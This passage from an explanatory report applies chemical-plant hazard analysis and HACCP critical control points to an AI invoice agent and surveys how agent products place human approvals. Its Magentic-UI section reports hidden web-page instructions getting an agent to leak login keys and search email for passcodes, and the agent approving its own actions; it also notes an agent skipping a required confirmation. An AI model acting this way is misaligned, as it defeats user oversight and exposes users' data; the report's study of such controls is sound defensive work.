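The choice of remedy also mattered. After the explosion, Williams put a relief valve on each reboiler. The CSB points out that a new valve would have been harder to get wrong than a lock, since it is either installed or not. It also cites industry guidance that a relief valve fails about one time in 100 when needed, compared with one in ten for a lock of this kind.

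### Faults that wait for each other

The Geismar explosion required propane in an idle vessel, closed valves and someone turning on the hot water. A team could have dismissed that combination as too much of a coincidence. *PHAs* (Miller and Lakhani, 2025), a list of common mistakes compiled by two safety consultants, warns about this reasoning, which the industry calls "double jeopardy". Teams drop a severe scenario because it would take several independent failures at once, though major accidents rarely have a single cause.

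The chance that two faults coincide depends on how long each one lasts. Suppose two independent faults each start on one day in 1,000 on average. If people fix each fault the same day, the two coincide on about one day in a million. But if the first goes unnoticed for 500 days each time, it is present about a third of the time, and the second starts while the first is present on about one day in 3,000. At Geismar, the closed valves weren't even a fault, because Williams normally left a standby reboiler that way.

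Agents that write to lasting records have the same problem, since a criminal's phone number can stay in a supplier record for months before it causes harm. Miller and Lakhani suggest assuming that the bad outcome happens and asking what would detect it or limit the damage. A team can do that without first agreeing on how the number got into the record.

### Kuraray: a hazard on the worksheet

At the Kuraray plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, the process hazard analysis team had predicted the accident fairly well. On 19 May 2018, operators were restarting a reactor after maintenance when the pressure rose. The emergency relief system opened and blew ethylene out of a horizontal pipe towards contractors, some of whom were welding. The gas caught fire and 23 workers were injured.

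The CSB describes the earlier study in *Ethylene Release and Fire at Kuraray America, Inc. EVAL Plant* (2022). In 2015, a few months after another relief system at the plant had released ethylene, the study team wrote that such a release could cause a fire or explosion and kill workers. It rated the risk for this reactor "undesirable", the middle of three grades. It also listed three safeguards that should keep the pressure from getting high enough to cause a release, but none of them worked.

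| Safeguard listed in 2015 | What went wrong in 2018 |
|---|---|
| An alarm sounds, and an operator opens a valve that sends gas to be burned safely | Operators were getting about 160 alarms an hour and had no procedure for when to open the valve |
| An automatic interlock acts when the pressure gets too high | An operator had turned it off while troubleshooting and left it off |
| A pressure switch closes the valves that feed the reactor | Closing the feeds could not remove the liquid ethylene already inside |

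The liquid was there because of low temperatures in the reactor, a hazard the team had discussed but treated as an operating problem with no safety consequences. During the 2018 restart, chilled liquid was circulating through the reactor's heat exchanger much earlier than usual, because staff were commissioning a new refrigeration system. Ethylene gas condensed and ran into the reactor. Operators then heated the reactor, which turned the ethylene back into gas and raised the pressure. A supervisor saw the low temperature that morning but was not worried, having seen it once before without anything bad happening.

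Two of the team's recommendations could have helped. One was to make the valve in the first row of the table open automatically, which Kuraray planned to do before the 2018 restart but postponed to 2019. The other was to study how ethylene releases might affect people nearby. Management declined and left no record of why, because company policy did not require one. An employee who attended the review meeting told investigators that there had been more than 90 recommendations, that the meeting was postponed three or four times, and that smaller items took up too much of it. Because a long list can itself be a problem, a team that applies nine guide words to seven steps should probably decide which few findings managers must see first.

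We can't estimate how often process hazard analyses fail from the Geismar and Kuraray reports, because the Chemical Safety Board investigates plants where something went wrong, not plants where an analysis prevented an explosion.

### Startup, shutdown and maintenance

Both accidents happened outside steady production. Kuraray was restarting a reactor, and the supervisor at Geismar was troubleshooting. In *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis*, Tew and Bridges (2017) say most studies are weakest here, and estimate that most PHAs address less than 10% of the hazards of startup, shutdown, and maintenance done while the plant is running.

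Tew and Bridges are consultants at the Process Improvement Institute, which leads PHAs and trains others to lead them. They base their results on thousands of studies that the firm's staff performed or managed. But estimating the share of hazards a study missed requires knowing how many there were, and the usual way to find out is to do a more thorough study, which is what the firm sells. *Necessity of Performing Hazard Evaluations (PHAs) of Non-normal Modes of Operation* (Bridges and Marshall, 2016) gives a similar estimate, that the usual approaches find 5% to 10% of such accident scenarios. It also says that perhaps 70% are being missed, which would mean that the studies find 30%, so I would not rely on the exact number.

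Their figures on accidents are more persuasive. Of 47 major accidents between 1987 and 2010, 69% happened during non-routine operations. Most continuous plants are shut down for 5% of the year or less. If non-routine work takes up 5% of the time, the accident rate during that work is about 42 times the rate during normal operation ((0.69 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (0.31 ÷ 0.95)). Bridges and Marshall put it at 30 to 50 times. They explain that many safeguards are bypassed or less effective during non-routine work, and that operators have less practice at it. They estimate that a worker's chance of making a mistake in a procedure is more than 1 in 100 in ordinary conditions and can reach 1 in 10 per task in non-routine ones.

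Bridges and Marshall's example from BP's Texas City refinery, which had a major explosion in 2005, shows how a sensible team can misjudge which safeguards are critical. The team had studied one unit in continuous operation and decided that a switch for detecting very high liquid levels in a column was not critical, because it expected that instruments in neighbouring units would show a problem and that an operator would see the level during rounds. But during startup, operators routinely filled the column above the range of its level instruments, and odd readings from neighbouring units were normal. The team's reasons applied only when the unit was already running. Bridges and Marshall think that a study of the startup would probably have caught this, though that is easier to say afterwards.

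A written procedure isn't enough either. In 2010, a heat exchanger ruptured at the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, and seven people died. The refinery's 2006 process hazard analysis had identified startup as non-routine work but noted that existing procedures covered it adequately. Tew and Bridges regard this as no analysis at all, because a hazard analysis is meant to find out what happens when someone doesn't follow the procedure.

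For each action in the procedure, they ask what happens if someone skips it or does it wrong. They use a longer set of guide words for the most dangerous procedures. After a 1989 disaster at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, Bridges led a study of the first rebuilt unit. The team spent three and a half weeks on about 200 sections of equipment in normal operation, then two and a half weeks on about 700 steps in the startup, shutdown and maintenance procedures. The second part led to new interlocks and larger relief valves, among other changes. It also took about 40% of the meeting time, which helps explain why many companies skip it.

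### A count that does not blame hazard analysis

*From Reports to Insights* (Al-Douri, Farmer and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the consultants. It reviewed 81 US incidents from March 2020 to January 2025, which together killed 14 people and caused $3.5 billion of property damage. It gave each incident one primary contributing factor and labelled any others secondary. Process hazard analysis (PHA) was never the primary factor, although it was sometimes a secondary one. The most common primary factors were equipment condition and reliability (22 incidents), human and organisational factors (19) and operating procedures (11).

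The absence of PHA from the primary factors is less reassuring than it looks, because a primary factor had to lead directly to the incident, and a bad study can't cause an incident unless something else goes wrong first. Safety culture was never a primary factor either. The review also has separate categories for hazard awareness, safeguards, design and management of change, any of which could include a hazard that a PHA should have found.

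A bigger problem is that Al-Douri and colleagues worked from CSB summaries of incidents that the agency had not fully investigated. Someone can write a short summary reporting that a corroded pipe leaked without reading the plant's old PHAs. If Geismar were summarized that briefly, readers might learn only that an operator opened the wrong valve on a vessel without a relief device, which sounds like human error or poor design. Investigators found the 2006 recommendation by going through years of worksheets, emails and tracking records. So the review is weak evidence that PHAs work well, and we can't use it to estimate how many hazards they miss.

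The study by Al-Douri and colleagues offers a useful check on where accidents happen. Of its 81 incidents, 41, or about half, occurred in normal operation, compared with 31% of the accidents that Bridges and Marshall counted. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because Al-Douri and colleagues count maintenance on running equipment as normal operation, while Bridges and Marshall count it as non-routine. Ten of the 41 incidents involved maintenance. Reclassifying them as non-routine brings the non-routine total to 50 of 81, or 62%, which is fairly close to Bridges and Marshall's 69%. The samples still differ, since one consists of very large accidents and the other of incidents that companies had to report.

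### When an agent leaves the normal path

The seven-step list for the invoice agent covers the equivalent of steady production and leaves out retries, error recovery, handovers, partial failures and maintenance. The agent might crash after preparing a payment, then restart and release it after a clerk has paid the invoice by hand. Or it might update a supplier's bank account, fail at the next step and pass the case to a clerk, who sees the new account in the record and assumes that someone has confirmed it. During maintenance, an engineer might turn off a payment limit to get one stuck invoice through and forget to turn it back on, much as the operator at Kuraray left the interlock off.

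We can't infer from the chemical plant percentages what share of agent failures begin this way, and the missing branch in El Yadouni and Li's payment workflow is only one small example. A team can still write down what the agent should do after a timeout, a crash or a handover, and then ask, for each action, what happens if the agent skips it or does it wrong. Tew and Bridges say their technique works on any procedure, even a computer program. When the team compares its diagram with the logs, it should also search for runs that include these events instead of relying on a random sample. If 2% of runs include a retry, a random sample of 60 has a 30% chance of containing none.

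## Deciding which steps are critical control points

The hazard worksheet for the invoice agent pairs each significant hazard with a measure that could control it. The team still has to decide at which step to apply each measure, and there is usually more than one option. For example, the company could catch a wrong amount when the agent extracts it from the invoice, when the agent matches it to the purchase order, or just before payment. The second principle of HACCP provides a way to choose among these steps.

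### What makes a step critical

A critical control point (CCP) is a step where a control measure is essential to control a significant hazard. In Codex Alimentarius, a measure is essential if its failure at that step could result in unsafe food. If another measure would still make the food safe, the step may be worth controlling, but it isn't a CCP. NACMCF uses the broader term "control point" for any step where someone can control a biological, chemical or physical factor.

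A step can be risky without being a critical control point. Step 1 of the invoice workflow, when the agent reads the mail, probably introduces more danger than any other step, because every forged email enters there. But a good forgery looks just like a real notice, so the agent can't control the hazard while reading it.

A step can also be important without being critical. If the agent can't extract the fields at step 2, nobody gets paid, and a misread amount affects every step that follows. But the misread amount does no harm if a check before the payment stops it. Food companies also care about things besides safety, such as the colour of a loaf, but NACMCF says they must use CCPs only for safety. Similarly, an accounts department might want to pay early enough to earn a discount. That is worth tracking, but a team that set out to prevent wrong payments and leaks should keep it out of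 the plan.

Prerequisite programmes can also control hazards. The table summarises how Codex Alimentarius compares them with CCPs and adds an example from the invoice agent.

| | Prerequisite programme | Control measure at a CCP |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | General conditions, usually not tied to one hazard | A particular step and a significant hazard |
| When the team identifies it | When it considers what the whole operation needs | After the hazard analysis |
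| Evidence that it works | Often comes from a manufacturer or regulator | The business should validate it |
| Monitoring | Where appropriate | Always, and continuously if possible |
| Response to a failure | Correct the practice, usually without touching the product | Correct the process and deal with the affected product |
| Invoice agent | The agent has no permission to edit phone numbers | Someone phones the supplier before a new bank account takes effect |

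The easiest way to tell a critical control point from other controls is by the response to a failure. If a cleaner misses a wall, the factory cleans the wall and sells the food, but if the pasteuriser runs too cold, the dairy has to deal with the affected milk. An exception is cleaning a machine between products with different allergens, where a failure may mean holding the food. The invoice agent's phone-number permission is probably another, because if someone left it open for a week, the company should check every number that changed during that time.

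### The four questions

The 2022 revision of Codex Alimentarius includes a decision tree for finding CCPs. For each significant hazard, the team answers the tree's questions at every step where that hazard arises. In the table, "deal with" means to prevent the hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Can prerequisite programmes control the hazard to an acceptable level at this step? | This step is not a CCP | Go to question 2 |
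| 2. Do specific control measures for the hazard exist at this step? | Go to question 3 | This step is not a CCP, so look at later steps |
| 3. Will a later step deal with the hazard? | The later step should be a CCP | Go to question 4 |
| 4. Can this step deal with the hazard? | This step is a CCP | Change the step, process or product to add a control measure |

Questions 2 and 4 differ, although the delegate of ISO, the international standards body, complained that they were the same. A step can have a control measure that is too weak. For example, a spam filter is a control measure against forged emails, but nobody would rely on it alone.

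According to a note to the tree, if controls at two steps are both needed for the same hazard, both steps are CCPs. Codex Alimentarius gives the example of spore-forming bacteria. Cooking kills the growing cells but can leave spores alive, so cooling must then stop them from germinating.

Under another note, if the team reaches the end of the tree without finding a CCP, the business has to modify the process or product to include a control, carry out a new hazard analysis, and go back to question 1. The tree therefore never leaves a significant hazard on the worksheet without a control.

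UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's food and agriculture institute, gives an example of several controls for one hazard. A producer of ground beef looks for metal fragments by eye, uses a magnet after the grinder, and passes the packaged meat through a metal detector. A team that uses a decision tree properly will find that only the final detector is a CCP, though the team may be tempted to list all three controls. The producer can keep the magnet as an ordinary control point.

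The main text of Codex Alimentarius has a looser rule, which says a step is not a CCP if another step has a control measure for the same hazard. If a team took this literally, two steps that could each control the hazard would rule each other out, leaving no CCP. The tree prevents this because the team only looks at later steps, and the last adequate step has no adequate step after it.

### What changed from the 2003 tree

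Many food companies learned HACCP from an older decision tree, which appears in Codex Alimentarius' *Recommended International Code of Practice General Principles of Food Hygiene* (2003). That tree first had the team ask whether any control measure existed at the step. If none did, the team asked whether control at this step was necessary for safety. If it was, they had to change the process, and if it wasn't, the step was not a CCP.

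If there was a control measure, the team asked whether the step was specifically meant to eliminate the hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level. If so, the step was a CCP. If not, the team asked whether contamination could reach unacceptable levels and, if it could, whether a later step would deal with it. If no later step would, the step was a CCP.

A footnote in the 2003 text warned that the tree did not suit some operations, such as slaughter, and that teams should use professional judgement with it. The Codex Committee on Food Hygiene finished a general rewrite of the text in 2019 but couldn't agree on a new tree, so it asked Brazil, Honduras, Jamaica and Thailand to draft one. The committee's *Proposed Draft Decision Tree* (2021) contains the four countries' explanation. Governments and industry bodies had commented on an interim draft that still contained several of the old questions,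 and two of the commenters thought no tree was needed.

The drafters deleted the question about whether control was necessary for safety. In the interim draft, a team reached this question only after agreeing that the hazard could exceed acceptable levels, that no later step would deal with it and that this step had no control measure. The team could then answer "no" and move on to the next hazard. The drafters asked where the hazard would be controlled, if not at this step or a later one. They worried that teams would use the question to disregard significant risks.

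They also deleted the question about contamination. It came second in the interim draft, and a dairy that answered it literally would get the wrong result for pasteurisation. Bacteria are already in the milk when it reaches the pasteuriser, and the heating neither adds any nor lets them multiply, so the dairy would answer "no" and conclude that the pasteuriser was not a CCP. With the questions in their 2003 order, the dairy would have got the right result, because it would already have said that the step was meant to kill bacteria.

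The 2022 tree also omits that shortcut for steps with a specific purpose, which matters for the invoice agent. The purpose of step 3 is to match the invoice to the purchase order, so under the 2003 tree it would be a CCP for wrong amounts, regardless of any later steps. Under the 2022 tree, the team first asks whether a later step will catch a wrong amount. If the company repeats the match before releasing the payment, that second match is the CCP instead.

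A smaller improvement applies when a later step will deal with the hazard. In 2022 the team has to name that step as the CCP, whereas in 2003 it wrote "not a CCP" and went on to the next hazard.

### The argument over prerequisite programmes

Question 1 was new, and USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate on the 52nd Session* (2022) describes a good deal of argument about it. ISO's delegate pointed out that the hygiene part of the Codex text already covers cooking, chilling and metal detection, which companies typically treat as CCPs. These steps would drop out of the HACCP plan if teams could count them as good hygiene at question 1. The International Dairy Federation thought any significant hazard needed HACCP, not just hygiene. The United States disagreed, because a hygiene practice that receives extra attention can control *Listeria*, which is a significant hazard.

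In its written comments, however, the United States had raised much the same concern as ISO, that a company could avoid a CCP it needed by saying that prerequisite programmes controlled all its hazards. The US delegation eventually supported the tree because this was unlikely to be common among businesses that follow the rest of the guidance. That isn't very reassuring, since the businesses to worry about are the ones that don't follow it. Campden BRI's *The top 5 HACCP food audit non-conformances and how to avoid them* reports that some teams name one decision tree in their plan but use another to get the answers they want.

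Some of the disagreement is only about words. According to UF/IFAS, some auditors insist that every significant hazard has a CCP, and they treat a hazard that a prerequisite programme already controls as not reasonably likely to occur. Other practitioners call the same hazard significant and let the prerequisite programme control it. The two groups end up with similar controls. The committee's discussion favoured the more flexible approach, and *New Guidance for Management of Biological Foodborne Outbreaks, and Identification of CCPs* (Leprêtre, 2022) stresses that a significant hazard does not automatically require a CCP.

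A plan can have no CCPs. In *Hazard analysis approaches for certain small retail establishments*, Ricci, Chemaly and colleagues (2017) studied butchers, grocers, bakeries, fish shops and ice cream shops for the European Food Safety Authority and concluded that prerequisite programmes could control all their hazards. A butcher who receives a carcass with *Salmonella* on it can chill it and keep it away from cooked food, but has no step that would remove the bacteria. Where a programme depends on a number, such as a refrigerator's temperature, Ricci and colleagues still want the shop to set a limit for it, monitor it and keep records.

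A team could misuse question 1 by counting the agent's written instructions as a prerequisite programme. An agent can break an instruction such as "don't pay unconfirmed accounts". The airline agent in Lin and colleagues' tests, for example, skipped a confirmation that its policy required. By contrast, an agent that lacks permission to make a change can't make it even if it tries. The team should answer "yes" only if it has evidence that the programme reduces the hazard to an acceptable level.

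### Placing the invoice agent's checkpoints

Suppose the company wants the agent to update suppliers' bank accounts, so it can't remove that permission. The table applies the tree to three hazards from the workflow. The hazard of a criminal's account appears twice because the answer depends on what happens at step 6.

| Hazard | Step | Q1: Are prerequisites enough? | Q2: Is there a control here? | Q3: Will a later step deal with it? | Q4: Can this step deal with it? | Result |
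|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to an account planted in an email, with no later check of the account | 4. Update the supplier record | No | Yes, a call to the number on file | No | Yes | Step 4 is a CCP |
| The same, but the company checks accounts against a verified list at release | 4. Update the supplier record | No | Yes, the same call | Yes, at step 6 | – | Step 4 is not a CCP |
| | 6. Release the payment | No | Yes, comparison with the list | No | Yes | Step 6 is a CCP |
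| Wrong or duplicate amount | 3. Match to the purchase order | No | Yes, an automated match | Yes, the match at step 6 | – | Step 3 is not a CCP |
| | 6. Release the payment | No | Yes, an automated match | No | Yes | Step 6 is a CCP |
| Confidential data in the confirmation email | 7. Email a confirmation | Yes, limits on data and recipients | – | – | – | No CCP |

The check at step 6 can catch the planted account only if the list contains accounts that someone has confirmed with the supplier through a separate channel, and the agent cannot edit the list. If a program at step 6 compared the payment only with the supplier record, which already holds the criminal's account, step 4 would be the CCP again.

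Someone still has to make a phone call before adding an account to the list. If the team's diagram includes that call as a step, the call and the comparison work in combination and both are CCPs. If another department maintains the list for the whole company, the team could reasonably treat it as a prerequisite programme. The Codex Committee on Food Hygiene gives supplier control as an example of a prerequisite programme that prevents many hazards.

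Wrong amounts and duplicates share a row because the same program can catch both, but it needs a separate comparison for each. Suppose a supplier sends a first invoice for €4,000 on a €10,000 order. If the agent misreads it as €400,000, a comparison with the order stops the payment. If the agent pays the invoice twice, the €8,000 total is still within the order, so the program also has to search past payments for the invoice number, including payments the bank is still processing.

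The match belongs at release because a clerk's correction can change the amount after step 3. The company may want to keep the match at step 3 as well, since it takes few resources and catches most errors while they are easy to fix.

For the confirmation email, the company could have the agent fill in a template with only the invoice number, the amount and the date. The email tool could refuse any recipient other than the contact the purchasing department registered. Then the email could contain hardly any confidential data and nobody outside the supplier could receive it, so no CCP is needed. The company should still test periodically that both restrictions are in place. The answer to question 1 would be different if the agent wrote the email freely after reading a mailbox containing other suppliers' prices. This remedy would have been harder to apply to the calendar agent that disclosed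 a medical appointment, because that agent needed the private data to do its job.

### A hazard with no control

A fourth hazard is that the company pays for goods that never arrived. This can happen when the supplier sends the invoice on the day of dispatch and the shipment goes missing. The invoice is genuine, the account belongs to the supplier, and the amount matches the order. None of the seven steps contains information about deliveries.

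The answer to question 2 is "no" at every step. Having a person approve each payment at step 6 wouldn't help either, because that person would have the same invoice and order as the agent. A company that places its checkpoints by instinct might well put a reviewer there and consider the hazard covered.

The process therefore has to change. The warehouse could record each delivery, and the program at step 6 could hold each payment until there is a matching record. For services such as consultancy, which don't arrive at a warehouse, the manager who ordered the work could confirm that it was done.

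The team then repeats the hazard analysis, because the new step has its own hazards. A warehouse worker may sign for a pallet without counting the boxes, or may forget to record a delivery, which makes the company pay an honest supplier late. A redesign can also take a task away from the agent. If the company found no reliable way to confirm new bank accounts, it could have a person make those changes instead.

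### Four objections to the tree

The questions in the tree all have yes-or-no answers, but risk is a matter of degree. A phone call to the supplier stops most forged account changes, but a criminal might have already put a false phone number in the record. Whether the call "deals with" the hazard depends on how much risk the company has decided to accept.

In the earlier example, criminals would get a false account past the company about six times a year without any calls. If the calls miss 5% of these attempts, the company would pay a criminal 0.3 times a year, or about once every three years. If it will accept one such payment every two years, the calls are enough and step 4 is a CCP. If it will accept only one every ten years, the answer to question 4 is "no". It might then add a second measure, such as a week's delay while a letter goes to the supplier's registered address. If that measure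 misses 10% of attempts, independently of the calls, the rate falls to 0.03 a year, or about once every 33 years. Both measures are then CCPs, because the company needs both.

The decision tree can handle hazards that are a matter of degree, but only if the team chooses the acceptable level before it starts. Regulations often set that level for food, but nobody has set one for an invoice agent, and a team that leaves it vague can get whichever answer it likes. The standard ISO 22000 adds a category between prerequisite programmes and CCPs, called the "operational prerequisite programme". *Making sense of PC CP PRP OPRP CCP definitions and interrelations*, a forum discussion that quotes the standard, describes it as a measure that controls a significant hazard and has a criterion for when to act.

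Another objection is that the team may rely on a later step that doesn't work. At Geismar, the 2011 team relied on a locked-open valve that wasn't there, and a team could make the same mistake at question 3. The 2022 tree helps prevent this because the later step becomes a CCP, which needs a critical limit, monitoring and verification. The team can also keep the earlier check even though it isn't critical. Question 3 is whether a later step *will* deal with the hazard, so a verified list that the company hopes to have by next spring doesn't count.

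A "yes" is weaker when somebody else controls the later step. The butcher relies on customers to cook the meat, and a company might rely on its bank to notice a wrong account name. Unless the company can find out whether the bank checks names, and how well, it should probably answer "no".

The tree also tends to place checks late in the process, because whenever two steps could each control a hazard, the later one becomes the CCP. The method began as an alternative to testing finished food in a laboratory, which can cover only a small sample. A metal detector on the packaging line is also a late check, but it examines every package. It also covers anything that goes wrong between the two steps, such as a fragment that falls into the meat after the magnet.

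A late check does no good if the harm has already happened or can't be undone. In UF/IFAS's cheddar example, *Staphylococcus aureus* can produce a toxin that later steps would not remove, so the CCP is the fermentation, where lactic acid stops the bacteria from growing. The invoice agent has a similar problem at step 4. A verified list at step 6 stops this agent from paying the criminal, but the false account stays in the supplier record, and staff elsewhere may copy it. Because the altered record is also a product of the workflow, the team should list "another department pays an account copied from the record" as a separate hazard. The check at step 6 can't control that hazard, so its CCP is step 4. In many agent systems, developers place approvals by asking directly whether an action is reversible, but a team using HACCP has to work this out through question 3.

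Finally, none of the four questions is about the time or money a control requires. If 100 invoices a month list a new account and each requires a ten-minute call, the calls take about 17 hours. The tree would give the same answer if they took 1,700. This is partly deliberate, because the expense of an essential control doesn't justify leaving the hazard uncontrolled, though it may be a good reason to choose a different control or redesign the process. Codex Alimentarius also allows small businesses to take their human and financial resources into account when they apply the method.

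To save money, a company might phone suppliers to confirm a new account number only when the invoice is over €500. A criminal could then send a forged invoice for €40 with a different account number. Once that account is in the record, the supplier's genuine invoice for €30,000 no longer looks like a change of account, so nobody calls. The decision tree avoids this mistake because the team applies it to the hazard, the false account in the record, rather than to the size of the payment. The tree is less helpful when a company has five essential controls but only enough reviewers for three. The company then has to compare how much harm each control prevents.

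### Why food companies try to have few CCPs

Food safety specialists tend to see a long list of CCPs as a fault, though people new to HACCP might expect a plan with fifteen to be safer than a plan with two. FDA's *How many critical control points (CCPs) should there be* says a plan needs only as many as are necessary for the likely hazards. UF/IFAS warns that too many burden the plan unnecessarily and too few could endanger safety. It adds that many plans now have fewer CCPs than they used to and put more emphasis on good prerequisite programmes. Food Safety Magazine connects the idea to the Pareto principle, that a "vital few" causes account for most problems and a "trivial many" for the rest.

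The main reason is that each CCP adds work, since the remaining five HACCP principles, from critical limits to record-keeping, apply to every one. CCPs that depend on someone's judgement, such as a visual inspection, are also difficult to set limits for and to monitor, according to UF/IFAS. A step where a reviewer decides whether an agent's email "looks fine" would have the same difficulty.

For the invoice agent, most of the extra work would come from false alarms. At the 1% false-alarm rate assumed earlier, checks at all seven steps would stop nearly 680 faultless invoices a month, while a single check would stop about 100. At a CCP, someone has to investigate each stop, decide what to do with the payment and record the cause. If that takes half an hour, seven CCPs would require about 340 hours a month and one would require 50. Staff who spend that much time on faultless invoices with seven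 CCPs are likely to develop approval fatigue.

A long list of CCPs can also mean that the team labelled every control point critical without asking whether a later step deals with the hazard, or that it lacks the prerequisite programmes that would make some CCPs unnecessary. For example, an agent with access to every mailbox and record needs many more checks than one that can read only invoices.

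The number of CCPs can still make a plan look simpler than it is. After the redesign, step 6 of the invoice workflow is one CCP, but the program there has to compare the account with the verified list, the amount with the order, the invoice number with past payments, and the order with the delivery record. Each comparison needs its own response when it fails. If the delivery record is missing, the company may only need to wait a few days, but if the account isn't on the list, someone should phone the supplier before the company pays.

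## The rules current agent systems use to place approvals

Developers of an agent product usually don't know which workflows their customers will give it, so they can't identify the critical control points in advance. Instead, they write general rules for when the agent must stop and ask a person, such as before any irreversible action. These rules take much less preparation than HACCP, and they put some of the invoice agent's checkpoints in different places than HACCP does.

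### How common approvals are

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed research on agent security up to April 2026, along with deployed agent products and security plugins. They found runtime approval, where an agent pauses until a person decides whether it may continue, in 15 of the 21 products, four of the 26 plugins and five of the 59 papers. The designs differ along six dimensions:

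| Dimension | Designs in use or proposed |
|---|---|
| What the person approves | A command, a batch of operations, a plan, a change to a file, or wider permissions |
| Granularity | Each command, each tool call, each plan, a whole session, or a level that depends on risk |
| Trigger | Every action, leaving a sandbox, high estimated risk, a dangerous pattern, the user's own rules, or low confidence |
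| Response options | Allow or deny, allow and remember, edit first, approve with comments, or several levels of permission |
| Ways to reduce fatigue | "Always allow", automatic approval inside a sandbox, risk screening, approval of plans or sessions, or no approvals at all |
| Information shown | Only the question, the raw command, an explanation of the risk, a preview of the change, or an outline of the plan |

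A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and programs an agent can reach. OpenAI's coding agent Codex acts freely inside a sandbox and asks for approval when a command would reach outside it. Google's Gemini CLI, also a coding agent, has a restricted mode in which it asks for approval for every action.

The most common way to reduce approval prompts is an "always allow" button, but each click permanently widens what the agent may do without asking. Anthropic reports that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%, but this is safe only if the sandbox is configured correctly. RTBAS, an academic system, estimates the risk of each action and asks only about the risky ones. It stopped every targeted attack in its tests with a 2% loss of usefulness, though Wang and colleagues found no production system that had adopted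 it. Most approval prompts in production systems show a single raw command, with no explanation of what could go wrong.

Wang and colleagues treat the popularity of human approval as large-scale evidence in its favour. Popularity is weak evidence, because a confirmation prompt is also easy to add and lets a vendor leave the decision to the customer. The survey relies on public documentation and doesn't measure how many harmful actions people stopped. None of its six dimensions covers which hazard an approval is meant to control. Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of agent products at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*. The developers used human oversight and limits on the agents' actions, among other measures, but had no reliable way to assess whether these worked.

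### Asking before irreversible actions

The simplest rule requires the agent to ask before doing anything that can't be undone. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files, and that applies this rule through a mechanism called an action guard. Developers give each type of action one of three labels. Uploading a file is "always irreversible", so the software asks the user to approve or reject it. Scrolling down a page is "never irreversible" and goes ahead automatically. Clicking a button is "maybe irreversible", since it might open a menu or place an order, so a separate language model reviews the proposed action and decides whether the user has to approve it.

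The researchers tried 24 attacks on Magentic-UI, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded with the default settings. When they turned the protections off, hidden instructions got the agent to leak private login keys and to search the user's email for one-time passcodes. The agent also logged in to its own web interface to approve actions itself, so an approval step offers little protection if the agent can reach the approval controls.

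These results are encouraging, but they don't isolate the effect of the action guard. The default protections also included plan approval, sandboxing and a fresh browser with no saved logins. Even if the 24 attacks were a random sample of those the agent will face, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to 12%. The results also don't show how often the guard stops harmless actions or lets irreversible ones through. The web-browsing benchmark scores don't show this either, because the software approved every action automatically in those runs.

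Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use the system for an hour each. Six thought the agent shouldn't need approval to put an item in a shopping cart, which is easy to undo. Participants did want to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. Four asked for a third option besides approve and reject. Mozannar and colleagues point out that developers have no ground truth for when to interrupt a user. A hazard worksheet could partly make up for this, because it records a reason for each interruption.

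Other systems use different rules for placing approvals. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where scientists use AI agents on shared computers. The website has approval controls for actions that change the state of the system, including many that can be undone.

*CASEL* (2026) uses a narrower rule, in which the agent asks a person only if an action is irreversible and has an estimated consequence score of at least 0.55. Other actions can run directly or after an automatic check, and reversible changes can also run in a sandbox first. The simulated tasks in its evaluation had 20 actions each, of which 14% were irreversible on average, so a rule that required approval for every irreversible action would interrupt someone almost three times per task.

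*SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark for deciding when background agents may act, instructs agents that reaching a commit point isn't enough reason to ask a person. Under these instructions, which were the same in all 15,900 trials, the agent should continue if confidence is high and the action is internal, reversible, free, supported by current evidence and possible with normal privileges.

### Low confidence and high cost

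Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, combines irreversibility with two further triggers. In simplified notation, the agent asks a person if

*p* < *τ*, or *a* ∈ *I*, or *c* > *B*

where *p* is the estimated probability of success, *τ* is a confidence threshold, *a* is the proposed action, *I* is the set of irreversible actions, *c* is the cost, and *B* is the most the agent may spend without asking. Any one of the three conditions is enough.

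The confidence test helps with a smudged scan, where the agent can tell it is guessing at the amount. It does little against a forged email, because the agent can be almost certain it has copied the criminal's account number correctly. The threshold also works only if the estimates are accurate, meaning that actions with an estimated 90% chance of success succeed about 90% of the time.

Separate thresholds for confidence and cost can give odd results. Suppose *τ* is 0.9, *B* is €5,000, and a failed action loses its whole cost. The agent would ask about a €10 action with an 11% chance of failure (an expected loss of €1.10) but not about a €4,900 action with a 9% chance of failure (an expected loss of €441), unless the second action was on the irreversible list. One variant in *CASEL* avoids this by multiplying the estimated chance of failure by the estimated consequence and counting the result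 against a budget.

### Deny, allow, then ask

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an "approval gate" with three stages. Deny rules first block dangerous actions unconditionally. Allow rules then let low-risk actions through. A person decides on any action that neither set of rules covers.

The order matters because an action that matches both lists gets blocked. Developers sort the actions by how easy they are to undo and how much damage they could cause. Huang and Zhou warn that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones are hard to maintain.

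Doshi and colleagues, who adapted STPA to the calendar agent, add a tier for things that must happen. The table gives their examples and similar ones for the invoice agent.

| Tier | Calendar agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Private data may not go into an email | The agent may not edit a supplier's phone number |
| Required | After each update, the agent emails every attendee once | Someone phones the supplier before a new bank account takes effect |
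| Allowed | The first email to each attendee after an update needs no approval | A confirmation email from a fixed template needs no approval |
| Confirmed | The user decides whether an email may include private information | A clerk decides which order an invoice belongs to when two could match |

Developers can adjust the tiers to match the risk they accept. A cautious developer could block all email once the calendar agent has listed the user's events. Another could allow emails from approved templates, or ask for confirmation only when the recipient is outside the company.

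The "required" tier is the closest to a critical control point, because a developer can use it to demand a specific control measure as well as a person's opinion. It is also the hardest to write without a hazard analysis. A developer can guess that deleting files is dangerous without knowing anything about the customer, but would think to require a phone call to a supplier only after considering the risk of forged emails.

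### Approving a plan once

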